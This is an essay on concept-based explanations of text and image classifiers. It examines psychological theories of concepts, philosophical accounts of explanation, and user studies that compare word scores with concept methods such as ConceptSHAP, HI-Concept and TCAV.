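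The size principle also suggests a problem with how people name the concepts they find in a network. ConceptSHAP pulls each concept vector toward its nearest phrases, and a person then reads those phrases to find what they share. But the nearest phrases are the most extreme examples, not a random sample. Suppose a vector responds to all complaints, a tenth of which are about acting, and its five nearest phrases are all about acting. Someone who treats them as a random sample will favour "complaints about acting" over "complaints" by a factor of 10⁵, before taking priors into account, and so choose a label that is too narrow.

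This prediction from Tenenbaum's model needs its own experiment, which could compare the labels people write after seeing the nearest phrases with those they write after seeing a random sample of all phrases scoring above the threshold. Labels based on the random sample should be broader and should better predict which new phrases activate the concept.

### Topics as groups of words

For the claim that people group words into topics, a better source is *Topics in Semantic Representation*, which Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum published in 2007. They treat a topic as a probability distribution over words, and a text as a mixture of topics. The probability of word w in text d is

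P(w | d) = Σ_z P(w | z) × P(z | d)

where z runs over the topics. They compared the model's predictions with human data, such as the words people name when asked what another word brings to mind.

A word can belong to several topics, and the context determines which is more likely. Suppose "cast" makes up 2% of the words in a topic about acting and 1% in a topic about fishing. If 90% of a text is about acting and 10% about fishing, an occurrence of "cast" comes from the acting topic with probability

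(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1) ≈ 0.95

Success at predicting people's word associations is evidence that people are sensitive to which words occur together. It does not show that describing a classifier by topics makes it easier for them to understand. A reader may easily use topics to follow a review and still prefer to see the exact words that produced its label.

Yeh and colleagues take the idea of topics from machine learning. They interpret their search as similar to a topic model in which each part of a text has a hidden topic, and the topics together determine the label. The concept scores correspond to the expected topics. The search may produce groups that look like human topics, but it also has to predict the label, which people sorting words by subject don't need to do.

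### Prototypes, exemplars and theories

Psychologists also disagree about what a concept is, and the main accounts have different implications for clusters of activations.

Prototype theory holds that people compare things with a typical or average member. Rosch and Mervis argued in 1975 that the members of categories such as fruit and vehicle need not share any defining features, only enough resemblance to one another. In a simple mathematical version, each category k has a central point μₖ, and a new item x goes to the category with the smallest distance

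‖x − μₖ‖

ACE's clustering step works the same way, assigning each piece of an image to the nearest centre. If people form concepts like this, one centre can stand for a concept, and the phrases closest to that centre should be the ones people find most typical.

Exemplar theory says that people remember individual examples and compare new items with all of them. In the version that Medin and Schaffer proposed in 1978, the similarity s(x, e) between a new item x and a stored example e is a product over their features. Each matching feature contributes a 1 and each mismatch a number between 0 and 1. The probability of placing x in category A instead of category B is

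P(A | x) = Σ_{a ∈ A} s(x, a) / [Σ_{a ∈ A} s(x, a) + Σ_{b ∈ B} s(x, b)]

The striped and plain animals from the discussion of concept regions show how this differs from a prototype. Tigers are at (1, 1) and zebras at (−1, −1), while lions are at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). Let each mismatch contribute 0.2. A new animal at (1, 1) then has these similarities:

| Stored example | Category | Similarity |
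|---|---|---|
| Tiger | striped | 1 |
| Zebra | striped | 0.04 |
| Lion | plain | 0.2 |
| Cow | plain | 0.2 |

The probability of "striped" is 1.04 / 1.44, or 0.72. Prototypes can't distinguish the two categories here, because both average to (0, 0). Concept activation regions are similar to exemplar theory because they also rely on comparing a new activation with individual examples. If people form concepts from exemplars, we have no reason to expect each concept to lie in one direction or one cluster.

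Murphy and Medin objected in 1985 that resemblance alone explains too little about how people form concepts. A plum and a lawnmower share endless properties, such as weighing less than a ton, so something has to determine which properties count. They argued that people's theories about the world do this. For example, someone who sees a party guest jump into a pool fully clothed may conclude that the guest is drunk because drunkenness would explain the behaviour, even though jumping into pools is not a usual feature of drunk people.

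Remarks in film reviews can belong together because they share an explanation. "I kept checking my watch" and "the man next to me was snoring" have little in common on the surface, but boredom explains both. A list of frequent words would not show a reader what unites them. A network could still give the two remarks similar activations, since it may have learned to treat them alike during training. Even then, a reader who sees the label "boredom" will interpret it using what they know about boredom. They might expect the concept to respond to complaints about a film's length, but the network may not have learned that connection.

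The dispute has not produced an agreed definition. In *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, Laurence and Margolis (1999) list among the field's controversies whether concepts are bundles of features or embody mental theories. They also consider the view that concepts have several types of structure. A decade later, in *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, Machery described the study of concepts as "in an odd state of disarray". In the book itself, he argues that prototypes, exemplars and theories are separate kinds of mental representation with little in common, and that psychologists should stop treating them as one.

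An explanation method could represent a concept by a direction, a cluster with one centre, or a region with several parts, and the claim that people think in concepts is not enough to choose between them. If Machery is right, the best choice could differ from one concept to another.

### Whether models group things as people do

An explanation by concepts assumes both that readers think in concepts and that the model groups inputs in a way close enough to theirs for a familiar label to be accurate. The psychology that Yeh and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues cite is relevant only to the first assumption. Even if people do reason with concepts, a network may not group its inputs as people would.

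Yeh and colleagues recognize that the second claim can fail. They note that if a set of concepts has very high completeness but makes no sense to people, the network may be relying on concepts that are hard to explain.

Some concepts that Zhao and colleagues found in a BERT model they had trained to sort news would be hard for a person to name. One ConceptSHAP concept had the keywords "one", "two", "gt", "new", "cl" and "lt". The codes "gt" and "lt" are probably left over from web pages, where they stand for angle brackets. No one would sort news articles this way, but removing this concept from the reconstruction had no measurable effect on the output. A more influential ConceptSHAP concept combined "apple", "NASA" and "Microsoft" with "red", "super" and "game", which looks like technology mixed with some sport.

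How familiar the groups look also depends on the layer. At the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, HI-Concept found a concept for government, one for China and one made up mostly of adjectives. At the last layer, it found sports, technology and politics. These are easier to recognize but also close to the classifier's labels, which are world, sports, business, and science and technology. Their familiarity may therefore reflect the labels people gave the model more than any general similarity to human thought.

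*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) measured the similarity more directly by comparing more than 40 language models with the results of three classic studies, two by Rosch and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978). The combined data from these studies cover 1,049 ordinary things in 34 categories. The models had between 300 million and 72 billion parameters. The method needs access to a model's internal vectors, so the comparison could not include closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude.

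Shani and colleagues sorted each model's vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories, then compared the two groupings by adjusted mutual information (AMI). A common form of this measure is

AMI = (I − E) / (H − E)

Here, I is the information that one grouping gives about the other, E is the amount expected by chance, and H is the average entropy of the two groupings. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. A score of 0.55 does not mean that 55% of the items are in the right category.

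All the models did better than chance. The average score was about 0.45 for the models' initial vectors, before any context, and about 0.55 at the best inner layer. Shani and colleagues picked each model's best layer by the same score they report, so the second figure is somewhat optimistic. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating some models 100 times its size. Older methods that give each word one fixed vector came close to the best scores of modern models.

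The models were much worse at reproducing typicality. For each item, Shani and colleagues measured how similar its vector was to that of the category name, for instance "robin" to "bird". They then compared the order of these similarities with the order of human ratings, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of items and dᵢ is the difference between an item's two ranks. A score of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. BERT reached 0.38, but most models that generate text were below 0.15.

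A small example illustrates how weak such correlations are. Suppose people rank five birds, from most to least typical, as robin, sparrow, eagle, chicken and penguin. A model that ranks them as eagle, chicken, robin, sparrow and penguin has differences of 2, 2, −2, −2 and 0, so ρ = 1 − 96/120 = 0.2. The model wrongly puts the eagle and the chicken ahead of the robin and the sparrow.

The layers that best separated categories matched typicality less well than the starting vectors did. So even when a layer's clusters have recognizable boundaries, the members may not be ordered from most to least typical as people would order them. For example, the phrases that score highest for "complaints about acting" might not be the ones a reader would consider the clearest complaints.

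However, this test measures how close each item is to the category's name rather than to the centre of the category's members. The word "bird" occurs in different sentences from "robin", so its vector may not represent a typical bird well. Typicality ratings are also harder to interpret after the odd-number experiments, which showed that people give them even when they know a definition. If a model failed to rank 3 above 447 as an odd number, that would not mean it had misunderstood odd numbers.

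Shani and colleagues draw a further conclusion: that models compress information efficiently, while people keep more of its meaning. They score a grouping C of the items X by

L = I(X; C) + β × distortion

The first term is the number of bits that a group gives about an item's identity:

I(X; C) = log₂|X| − (1/|X|) Σ_c |c| log₂|c|

where |X| is the number of items and |c| the number in group c. Eight items in two groups of four give 3 − 2 = 1 bit. In groups of six and two, they give about 0.81 bits. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. Lower values of L count as more efficient, and the models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories.

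The comparison is biased towards the models. Measuring distortion requires a vector for each item, and the human data contain only categories and ratings, so the vectors have to come from a model. The models' clusters come from k-means, which searches for groups with low distortion among those same vectors. Human categories would probably score worse on distortion even if people organized their knowledge very efficiently. The result confirms that the two groupings differ, but it is weak evidence about why.

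The match with human categories also changes during training. Shani and colleagues examined 57 saved versions of OLMo-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. Its AMI with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps. Later, the best-matching layer moved from the 29th to the 23rd. A layer that gives recognizable concepts in one version of a model may therefore not be the best choice in the next.

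These measurements use single words such as "robin" and "chair", whereas concept methods group phrases or whole texts, often in a model with extra training on one task. Training a model to separate praise from criticism could lead it to group phrases by sentiment when people would group them by subject. A closer test would be to have people sort phrases from film reviews into groups, then compare their groups with the clusters in the classifier's activations. The AMI between people's groupings would show how high a score to reasonably expect from the classifier.

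## Whether people explain better with general patterns

The argument for concepts also assumes that reasoning over many cases helps people explain things. If so, someone who asks why a review got a negative label should benefit from knowing how the classifier treats reviews in general. Some philosophers support this assumption by arguing that a full explanation always contains something general. Experiments in which people who tried to explain things found broad patterns also support it. But people often ask about a single event, and a broad pattern can be wrong about that event.

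### Explanation by general laws

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, start with a thermometer that someone plunges into hot water. The mercury drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms and expands first, which leaves more room for the mercury, and then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass. This explanation combines facts about the event with general laws about heat. Its form is

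C₁, …, Cₖ, L₁, …, Lᵣ ⊢ E

where the Cs describe the particular conditions, the Ls are general laws, E describes what happened, and ⊢ means that E follows logically. The laws must be necessary for the deduction, and all the statements must be true.

On this view, even a question about one review needs a partly general answer. "This review contains three complaints and one compliment" is a condition, and "the classifier labels a review negative if complaints outnumber compliments" would be a law. The negative label follows only from the two together. A word score for one review is therefore incomplete because it doesn't include a law, and so is a global explanation without facts about the review.

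Most concept explanations do not provide a law of this kind either. Nobody can deduce a review's label from a TCAV score of 0.75 for acting, or from a ConceptSHAP score of 0.28 for strong criticism. A list of rules that imitates the network comes much closer, provided it gives the same label as the network for that review.

Hempel and Oppenheim add that an explanation is fully adequate only if people could have used it to predict the event. This is close to the idea behind simulatability. They give the example of explaining that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed. Nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone, so they call such explanations incomplete.

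### Explanation as unification

A correct deduction from a law is not always an explanation. Kitcher's *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* reviews several well-known counterexamples. Someone can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the position of the sun. They can also deduce the height from the shadow and the sun's position, but this does not explain why the pole is that tall. If a magician casts a spell on some salt, "all hexed salt dissolves in water" is true but does not explain why the salt dissolved. Similarly, the word "hot" in "hot mess" can predict a negative label without explaining it.

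Kitcher (1981), in *Explanatory Unification*, proposed that explaining means unifying. In the later essay, he describes science as deriving many facts by using the same patterns of argument again and again. For a body of beliefs K, the best explanations are the set of derivations E(K) that best balances using few patterns against reaching many conclusions. The value of an explanation therefore depends on what else its pattern explains. The patterns must also be restrictive, because a pattern that fitted any argument would unify everything trivially.

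One of Kitcher's examples favours a general explanation even for a single event. A person struggles for hours to untangle a telephone cord. Tracing how each move led to the next tangle would leave out the main point, that only certain kinds of moves can undo a tangle of that shape. Similarly, listing the effect of every word in a long review could obscure a simple rule that the classifier follows.

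Yet Kitcher also accepts that citing a regularity often explains very little. If someone asks why a piece of copper expanded when heated, "all copper expands when heated" hardly helps. The four concepts that Yeh and colleagues found in film reviews have the same weakness, because they mostly amount to degrees of approval.

These theories give a good reason to include general information in an explanation, but they do not show that readers understand such explanations more easily. The theories describe ideal scientific explanations, which Kitcher distinguishes from what people say when they explain something to each other. Philosophers also dispute whether unification can solve the flagpole problem.

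### How explaining helps people find patterns

Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, tested whether trying to explain leads people to broad patterns. Participants studied eight alien robots, four called "glorps" and four called "drents". Two rules separated them:

- Body shape: three of the four glorps had square bodies and three of the four drents had round ones, so this rule was right for 75% of the robots.
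- Feet: all glorps had pointy feet and all drents had flat feet, so this rule was right for every robot. It was harder to notice because each robot's feet had a different shape.

In the first experiment, participants saw each robot for 50 seconds and typed either an explanation of why it might belong to its type or a description of it. In the second, they talked about two of the robots, either explaining or saying whatever they were thinking. In the third, they saw all eight robots for two minutes and either explained their types or studied them freely. Afterwards, participants sorted new robots and reported any difference they had noticed between the types.

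| Experiment | Relied on the foot rule: explaining | Relied on the foot rule: comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| 1: compared with describing | 26 of 75 (35%) | 6 of 75 (8%) |
| 2: compared with thinking aloud | 48 of 120 (40%) | 16 of 120 (13%) |
| 3: compared with free study | 17 of 60 (28%) | 8 of 60 (13%) |

Explaining helped participants find the foot rule in all three experiments, but most explainers still missed it. The effect does not seem to come from paying more attention to the feet, because participants who described the robots mentioned feet more often than those who explained. The request to explain also does not seem to have worked just by hinting that there was a rule. In the first experiment, 40 explainers and 46 describers relied on one of the two rules, not a significant difference. In the third, both groups thought it about equally likely that a single feature separated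 the types.

The experiments support the use of concepts in one respect. "Pointy" is a category that covers several foot shapes, so participants had to form that category before they could state the rule. Participants who explained also used more abstract terms for the robots' colours, although colour had nothing to do with the robots' types.

However, the result shows that trying to explain helps people find patterns. It does not show that receiving a pattern helps them explain, which is the assumption in the argument for concepts. *Explanation Supports Hypothesis Generation in Learning* separates coming up with hypotheses from judging them, and finds that explaining helps people come up with them. Someone who reads a list of concepts does not have to come up with anything, so they may miss much of this benefit. It might be more useful to show people varied reviews with their labels and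 ask them to explain the labels before showing them the concepts.

Explaining may also weaken memory for individual cases. In the first experiment, participants who described the robots were better than those who explained at recognizing robots that fitted the body rule, though the other two experiments found no significant difference in memory. The details of a case may matter more than the pattern to someone checking an individual decision.

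### Patterns with exceptions

The foot rule had no exceptions, but simple descriptions of neural networks usually do. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder tested the effect of such exceptions in *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013). They asked 240 participants to learn which of ten vehicles were "Daxes" and which were "Kezes". Each vehicle had its own colour and one feature that suited it to a hot or cold climate, such as heavy insulation. In one version, climate separated the two types perfectly. In the other, two of the ten vehicles were exceptions, so only someone who remembered the colours could classify them all correctly.

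Participants kept going through the ten vehicles until they classified them all correctly or had completed 15 rounds. When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of those who explained never got all ten right, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. When it had none, explainers learned slightly faster, but the difference was not significant. In both versions, explainers made fewer errors on the climate features and more on the colours.

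This version of the task was unusually hard for people who look for patterns, because the exceptions changed at random from one round to the next. A second experiment, with 164 participants, kept the exceptions fixed. Participants learned which of ten people often gave to charity, and could use age and personality or remember each person by name and picture. Williams and colleagues asked one group to explain each person's behaviour while studying, and told the other group that they would have to explain it later. When the age and personality patterns each had two exceptions, the group that explained while studying made more errors, especially on the exceptions. The difference on exceptions was significant by the second of five rounds and remained in the last.

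The questions concerned individual vehicles and people, but participants looked for general patterns without being prompted and held on to them despite repeated corrections. Someone explaining why a classifier labelled one review negative may do the same and conclude, for example, that complaints about acting always count against a film. If sarcastic complaints have the opposite effect, a global explanation that leaves out sarcasm would reinforce the mistake.

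But ten items are few enough to learn by heart, which makes patterns look less useful than they are. Nobody can memorize a classifier's output for every possible review, so a pattern that is right 80% of the time still helps with new ones. Williams and colleagues also note that ignoring exceptions can help people learn when the observations are noisy. A global explanation should still come with some cases where it fails.

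In the second robot experiment, 30 of the 60 participants who explained the two exceptions to the body rule later sorted new robots by their feet, compared with 21 of the 60 who explained robots that fitted the rule. The difference was not quite significant, but it suggests that asking people to explain exceptions may help them find a better pattern.

### Questions about a single event

Lombrozo and Vasilyeva point out in *Causal Explanation* that people often make causal claims to answer a question about why or how something happened. Such a question usually has an unstated alternative. Kitcher discusses Bas van Fraassen's theory that "Why P?" is short for "Why P rather than some alternative?" When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the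 priest presumably wanted to know why he robbed anyone at all.

Van Fraassen represents a question as

⟨P, X, R⟩

where P is the fact to explain, X is a set of possibilities that includes P and its alternatives, and R determines which kinds of facts are relevant. For a negative film review, X might contain the other label for the same review. Or the person asking might have seen a positive label on a very similar review and want to know what makes the difference.

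Methods that score words already make a comparison, but it may not be the one the user has in mind. Leave-one-out compares the review with the same text minus one word, while integrated gradients compare it with a baseline that no one would write. A global list of concepts does not compare the review with anything, but it can help answer the user's question if the user also knows how strongly each concept is present in the two reviews.

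Contrastive questions are compatible with general laws. In Kitcher's combination of the two theories, an ideal answer contains a law that implies that P happened and that the alternatives did not. He also warns that the contrast alone is not enough, because without limits on R, any true statement could count as an explanation of any other.

Everyday explanations are also selective. A person who blames a burst tyre for an accident leaves out the road, the driver and the laws of motion. Hempel and Oppenheim allow that such gaps can be harmless when people could fill them in. For example, someone can say that a lump of sugar disappeared because it went into hot tea, since most listeners already know that sugar dissolves.

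People usually lack the general knowledge about a neural network that they would need to fill in what a selective explanation leaves out. A reader who is told that the word "slow" produced a negative label will probably rely on their own beliefs about film reviews and assume that the classifier counts slowness against a film. But the classifier might respond to "slow" only when the word appears near "boring". This is a good reason to add some general information to a selective local explanation, such as how the same word affects other reviews, but not to replace the explanation of this review with a description of the whole model.

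### The working-memory argument

Another argument for concepts is that people can hold only a few things in mind at once. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* cites psychological research for a limit of about four or five interacting variables, and uses that limit to justify short explanations. Scoring each word of a 200-word review gives 200 scores, too many to consider together. Grouping the words into five themes leaves the reader with only five scores.

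This supports using larger units, but not preferring global explanations to local ones. Grouping words into themes shortens an explanation of one review as well as one of the whole classifier, and the paper applies the same size limit, k, to both.

A wider scope can even make an explanation harder to hold in mind. If k features interact and each has c possible values, the number of combinations is

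cᵏ

A global explanation has to cover every combination of feature values. Four features with three values each have 81 combinations, and five have 243. In a local explanation, every feature has a known value, so the reader starts from one combination and needs to consider only a few changes to it. A global explanation is much simpler if the features do not interact, because the reader can then consider each one separately.

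Concepts also save effort only if the reader already understands them. Most people can remember "acting" as a single item, but the odd group of keywords that includes "gt" and "lt" in Zhao and colleagues' experiments is still six items to remember. Showing only the five highest-scoring words would also keep an explanation short, but it would leave out what the other words contributed.

Global explanations save time for someone who has to understand thousands of predictions, because reading one general account is faster than reading thousands of local ones. This advantage has little to do with the limits of working memory.

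### A loan applicant and an auditor

The best scope depends on who is asking. Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if the applicant meets two conditions:

- debt payments take up at most 40% of income
- income is at least £30,000 for a man or £33,000 for a woman

The model's decisions on 1,000 applicants, half of them women, might look like this:

| Applicants | Number | Decision | Would changing only gender change it? |
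|---|---|---|---|
| Debts too high, income at least £33,000 | 240 | Rejected | No |
| Debts acceptable, income under £30,000 | 60 | Rejected | No |
| Women with acceptable debts, income from £30,000 to just under £33,000 | 30 | Rejected | Yes |
| Men with acceptable debts, income from £30,000 to just under £33,000 | 30 | Approved | Yes |
| Debts acceptable, income at least £33,000 | 640 | Approved | No |

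A woman who earns £28,000 and spends 20% of it on debts asks what she could change to get a loan. She needs a local explanation, which is that she has to earn £5,000 more. A global explanation would mislead her, because high debts account for 240 of the 330 rejections and she might decide to pay hers off, which would make no difference to her result.

The applicant's local explanation would mislead an auditor who asks whether the model uses gender. Changing only her gender would not change the decision, because £28,000 is too little for a man as well. But changing only gender would reverse the decision for 60 of the 1,000 applicants. The model would approve 700 of them if all were men and 640 if all were women.

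A single local explanation can prove that the model uses gender if it covers someone whose outcome depends on gender, such as a woman with acceptable debts and an income of £31,000 who would get the loan if she were a man. No single case can prove that the model ignores gender, because the effect may appear only for other applicants. If the auditor checks n applicants at random, the probability of missing the effect is about 0.94ⁿ, which is 54% for ten applicants and 5% for fifty.

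A global explanation can mislead the auditor too if it is short. By the measure in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, the global relevance of income and debt (how often applicants who match on both get the same decision) is

0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.97

because these features settle the decision for 94% of applicants, and the other 6% are evenly split between men and women. An explanation limited to two features would therefore look almost perfect while leaving out gender. The auditor needs to test for gender specifically, across all applicants, instead of relying on a list of the most important features.

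Comparing the changes that different applicants need would also reveal the problem. A man with the applicant's income and debts would need to earn only £2,000 more. Her explanation is correct and useful to her, but it does not include this comparison.

The auditor and the applicant may also need explanations in different units. If the model reads application letters instead of forms, there may be no gender field for the auditor to change. Names, pronouns and membership of a women's football club could all reveal gender, so the auditor needs a concept that covers them all, and has to vary it without changing what the letters say about income and debt. The applicant still needs an income figure, because a high score for a concept such as "financial stability" would not tell her how much more she has to earn.

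## What user studies show about words, concepts and scope

User studies can test whether people understand a model better through concepts than through word scores. The studies so far use quite different tasks. In some, participants name what the examples of a concept have in common, or say how helpful an explanation seems. In others, they predict the model's output, or edit an input so that the output changes.

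Only prediction and editing tasks test whether someone understands the model. A person who reads ten phrases about acting can name the concept "acting" without knowing whether such phrases raise the model's score for a film review, lower it or have no effect. To predict the score or change it on purpose, they have to know something about how those phrases affect it.

### Naming a concept

Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether people could see what the image clusters from ACE had in common. In their first test, 30 participants looked at sets of six images and picked the one that did not belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

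Both scores are so close to 100% that the test cannot show which kind of concept is clearer. Its difficulty also depends on how much the odd image resembles the others. Calm water would be hard to spot among pieces of wavy water, while a wheel would be easy.

In the second test, 30 participants chose the more meaningful of two groups of image pieces, one from a single cluster and the other selected at random from images of the same class. They chose the cluster 95.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% used one of the two most common words. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

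Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that the concepts have consistent meanings across people, but 56% is a fairly modest level of agreement. If 56% choose one word, 21% choose another and everyone else chooses a different word, two participants picked at random will agree with probability

0.56² + 0.21² ≈ 0.36

The difference between "person" and "face" could matter to someone using the label to predict the model's behavior, because only a reader who sees "person" will expect a picture of hands to count.

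Yeh and colleagues used artificial images in which five of 15 shapes determined the labels, so they could check whether people named the right concepts. Twenty participants each tried two of five search methods, with eight people testing each method. For every concept, participants looked at the ten nearest image pieces and picked, from a list of all 15 shapes, the one the pieces had in common.

| Search method | Relevant shapes found (of 5) | Answers that matched the most common answer (of 5) |
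|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues' search | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| PCA | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| k-means clustering | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| ACE, with square patches | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| ACE, with irregular segments | 2.8 | 4.8 |

Participants largely agreed on the concepts from every method. With the first version of ACE, they gave the most common answer for 4.6 of the five concepts on average, but found only three of the five relevant shapes. The other concepts must have repeated a shape or shown one that had no effect on the labels, so people can agree on a name for a concept even when it is irrelevant to the labels.

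The list of shapes also made naming concepts easier than it would be for film reviews, where someone looking at the phrases nearest to a concept has no list to choose from.

### Ratings and preferences

Some researchers ask people directly whether an explanation helps. Yu and colleagues had four annotators evaluate LACOAT, which explains a prediction by showing a cluster of similar words or sentences and a written description of it. Three annotators judged each of the 50 examples after seeing the model's prediction.

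| Judgment | Model was right (28 examples) | Model was wrong (22 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| The cluster is related to the input | 28 | 20 |
| The cluster helps to explain the prediction | 27 | 17 |
| The written description helps to explain the prediction | 16 | 1 |
| The written description of the cluster is accurate | 17 | 5 |

The clusters received high ratings, but the study had no comparison group. Annotators already knew the prediction, and people who know the answer can often find a reason for it in whatever they see. The clusters may also have done little more than repeat the prediction. For sentiment, Yu and colleagues found that the last-layer cluster had the same label as the prediction over 99% of the time in the training data. Five positive sentences next to a positive prediction can seem to explain it without giving any information beyond the label.

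A useful control would show some annotators a cluster chosen for a different text with the same predicted label. If they rated it just as helpful, the ratings would not be evidence that LACOAT had found the right cluster.

In the survey for *GnnXemplar*, 60 participants saw the same explanation of a network's prediction as text and as a drawing of part of the graph, and said which they preferred. They made five comparisons each and chose the text in 200 of the 300. Counting by person is safer because one participant's five answers are not independent. By that count, 45 people chose text more often and 15 chose drawings more often.

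The preference was weakest, at 36 to 24, for a question where the researchers deliberately used a small, simple drawing. This suggests that people were reacting to clutter as well as format. Both versions had the same content, so the survey is evidence about presentation, not about scope or units.

People may rate an explanation highly even if it doesn't help them. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped people work out how the model would respond to an altered input. Explanations that combined several methods were among the best rated, but they did not clearly improve people's predictions for text or tables.

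### The caption experiment

Researchers often cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues as evidence against explanations built from low-level features. Kim's team trained four image networks to recognize zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and wrote a caption at the bottom of the training images. For one network, the caption always named the right class. For the others, a random word replaced the correct caption with a fixed probability, which was 100% for the last network.

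Each network could learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, Kim and colleagues tested the networks on images without captions. If a network's accuracy stayed high, it must have been using the picture. All four networks relied mainly on the picture to recognize cabs, but some relied more on the caption to recognize cucumbers.

They then recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, to judge the first and last networks from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most. Half of the maps came from integrated gradients and half from SmoothGrad. Each person judged a single network in six tasks, one for every combination of class and type of map. A task had three steps:

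1. Look at four images with their maps.
2. Rate the importance of the picture and of the caption to the network, each on a ten-point scale.
3. Rate their own confidence on a five-point scale.

Using the maps, people correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The 50 participants did six tasks each, so the margin of error is about 6 percentage points even if all 300 judgments are independent. In more than half of the conditions, participants' ratings of the picture and the caption either did not differ significantly or favored the wrong one. For example, when the network was trained with correct captions, participants thought the caption mattered more for cabs, although the network relied on the picture.

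People could average 52% without guessing if the maps influenced them strongly, but in the wrong direction about half the time. Kim and colleagues report that whenever one type of map led people to the right answer, the other type did not. If people were right 80% of the time with one type and 24% with the other, the average would be 52%.

Participants were very confident about a similar share of their right and wrong answers, so their confidence did not indicate which answers to trust. Ghorbani and colleagues cite this experiment to argue that feature-based explanations are open to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The confidence ratings show that people can misread a map without noticing. Showing confirmation bias would also require knowing what participants believed beforehand, and Kim and colleagues do not report asking them.

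Participants in the experiment saw saliency maps but no TCAV scores. Kim and colleagues checked the scores themselves and found that they closely matched the networks' accuracy on images without captions. The study therefore tested whether TCAV scores were accurate and whether people could read saliency maps. Comparing the two directly would require a second group of participants who saw TCAV scores instead of maps.

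A group shown TCAV scores would probably do very well, but for an uninteresting reason. The researchers had already chosen "picture" and "caption" as the two concepts, so participants would only have to see which score was higher, while people who saw saliency maps had to work out a pattern across four images. The comparison would also change both the scope and the unit of explanation, because TCAV scores describe a whole class using concepts and saliency maps describe single images using pixels.

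The result is also hard to apply to text, because a highlighted word is ambiguous in different ways from a bright patch that covers part of a caption and part of a cab.

### Predicting the model's output

*Evaluating Explainable AI* tested word scores more directly. Participants gave over 2,100 responses in two tasks. In forward simulation they predicted the model's output for a new input, and in counterfactual simulation they predicted its output for an altered input.

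LIME improved both kinds of prediction for a model that classified rows of a table. For text, no method clearly improved both. A method that used prototypes, or representative cases, and the one that combined several methods did best on average.

The difference may arise because every row of a table has the same columns. Someone who learns that income mattered for one person can look at income for the next. In film reviews, the word that mattered most in one text may not occur in the next, so a reader has to guess which other words the model treats the same way. Concepts group such words, so they could help here. That makes them worth testing on text, but it doesn't show that they work.

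Zhao and colleagues tested HI-Concept by asking participants which of four topics a model would assign to each of 100 news articles. Participants saw the articles first without explanations and later with them. The explanations from HI-Concept and ConceptSHAP were highlights in the article and keywords for the concept.

For comparison, participants also saw word scores from a method based on Polyjuice, which uses the language model GPT-2 to write altered versions of a text. The method uses these versions to calculate Shapley values for the words.

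| Explanation | Predictions that matched the model | Seconds per question | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HI-Concept | 80.5% | 9.3 | 3.5 |
| Polyjuice | 73.5% | 7.6 | 2.6 |
| None | 72.5% | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| ConceptSHAP | 68.5% | 10.6 | 2.7 |

Participants did best with HI-Concept and were also most confident with it. Polyjuice made them faster but less confident, and hardly changed their accuracy. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people decided quickly because Polyjuice gave high scores to only a few words.

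The study had only four participants, all doctoral students working in areas related to AI. Each judged 50 articles without explanations, and the percentages in the table are consistent with 200 answers per condition. If so, HI-Concept raised the number of correct predictions from 145 to 161, or four more per person. If the answers were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the improvement would run from about 0 to 16 percentage points. Comparing answers on the same articles could narrow this range, but results from only four people are hard to generalize.

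The order of the conditions is another problem. Participants saw the articles first without explanations, then with ConceptSHAP's and finally with HI-Concept's. A second or third look at the same article could improve a prediction regardless of the explanation. Repetition alone probably doesn't explain the results, because accuracy fell in the second round, when participants saw ConceptSHAP's explanations. But that fall was only eight answers out of 200, so it could be due to chance.

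The explanations may also have given away the answers, because some of HI-Concept's concepts, such as sports, closely match the four topics. Zhao and colleagues had the language model GPT-3.5 summarize a concept's keywords in a short label. A participant who sees "sports" beside an article will probably predict "sports", and will usually be right.

Correctly predicting the model's label counts as a success in the study, but the participant may have learned nothing about how the model classifies other articles. Even an explanation that consisted only of the predicted label would score 100%. Researchers can prevent this by removing explanations before the test, or by asking about altered articles for which the model might give a different label.

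Zhao and colleagues also give an example of a mistake that HI-Concept helps to explain. A report about the American men's basketball team playing Spain in a quarterfinal in Athens belonged to world news, but BERT labelled it sports. HI-Concept highlighted "dream team", "game" and the names of countries, while ConceptSHAP highlighted less informative phrases such as "on Thursday". HI-Concept's highlights look more relevant, but most people would call this article sports without any explanation, so they could predict the mistake without knowing anything about the model.

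The 12-point difference between HI-Concept and ConceptSHAP is the most informative comparison in the study, despite the problem with the order. Both methods explain by concepts and present them in the same form, but people did better with one than with no explanation, and worse with the other. If the difference is real, using concepts is not enough to make an explanation helpful.

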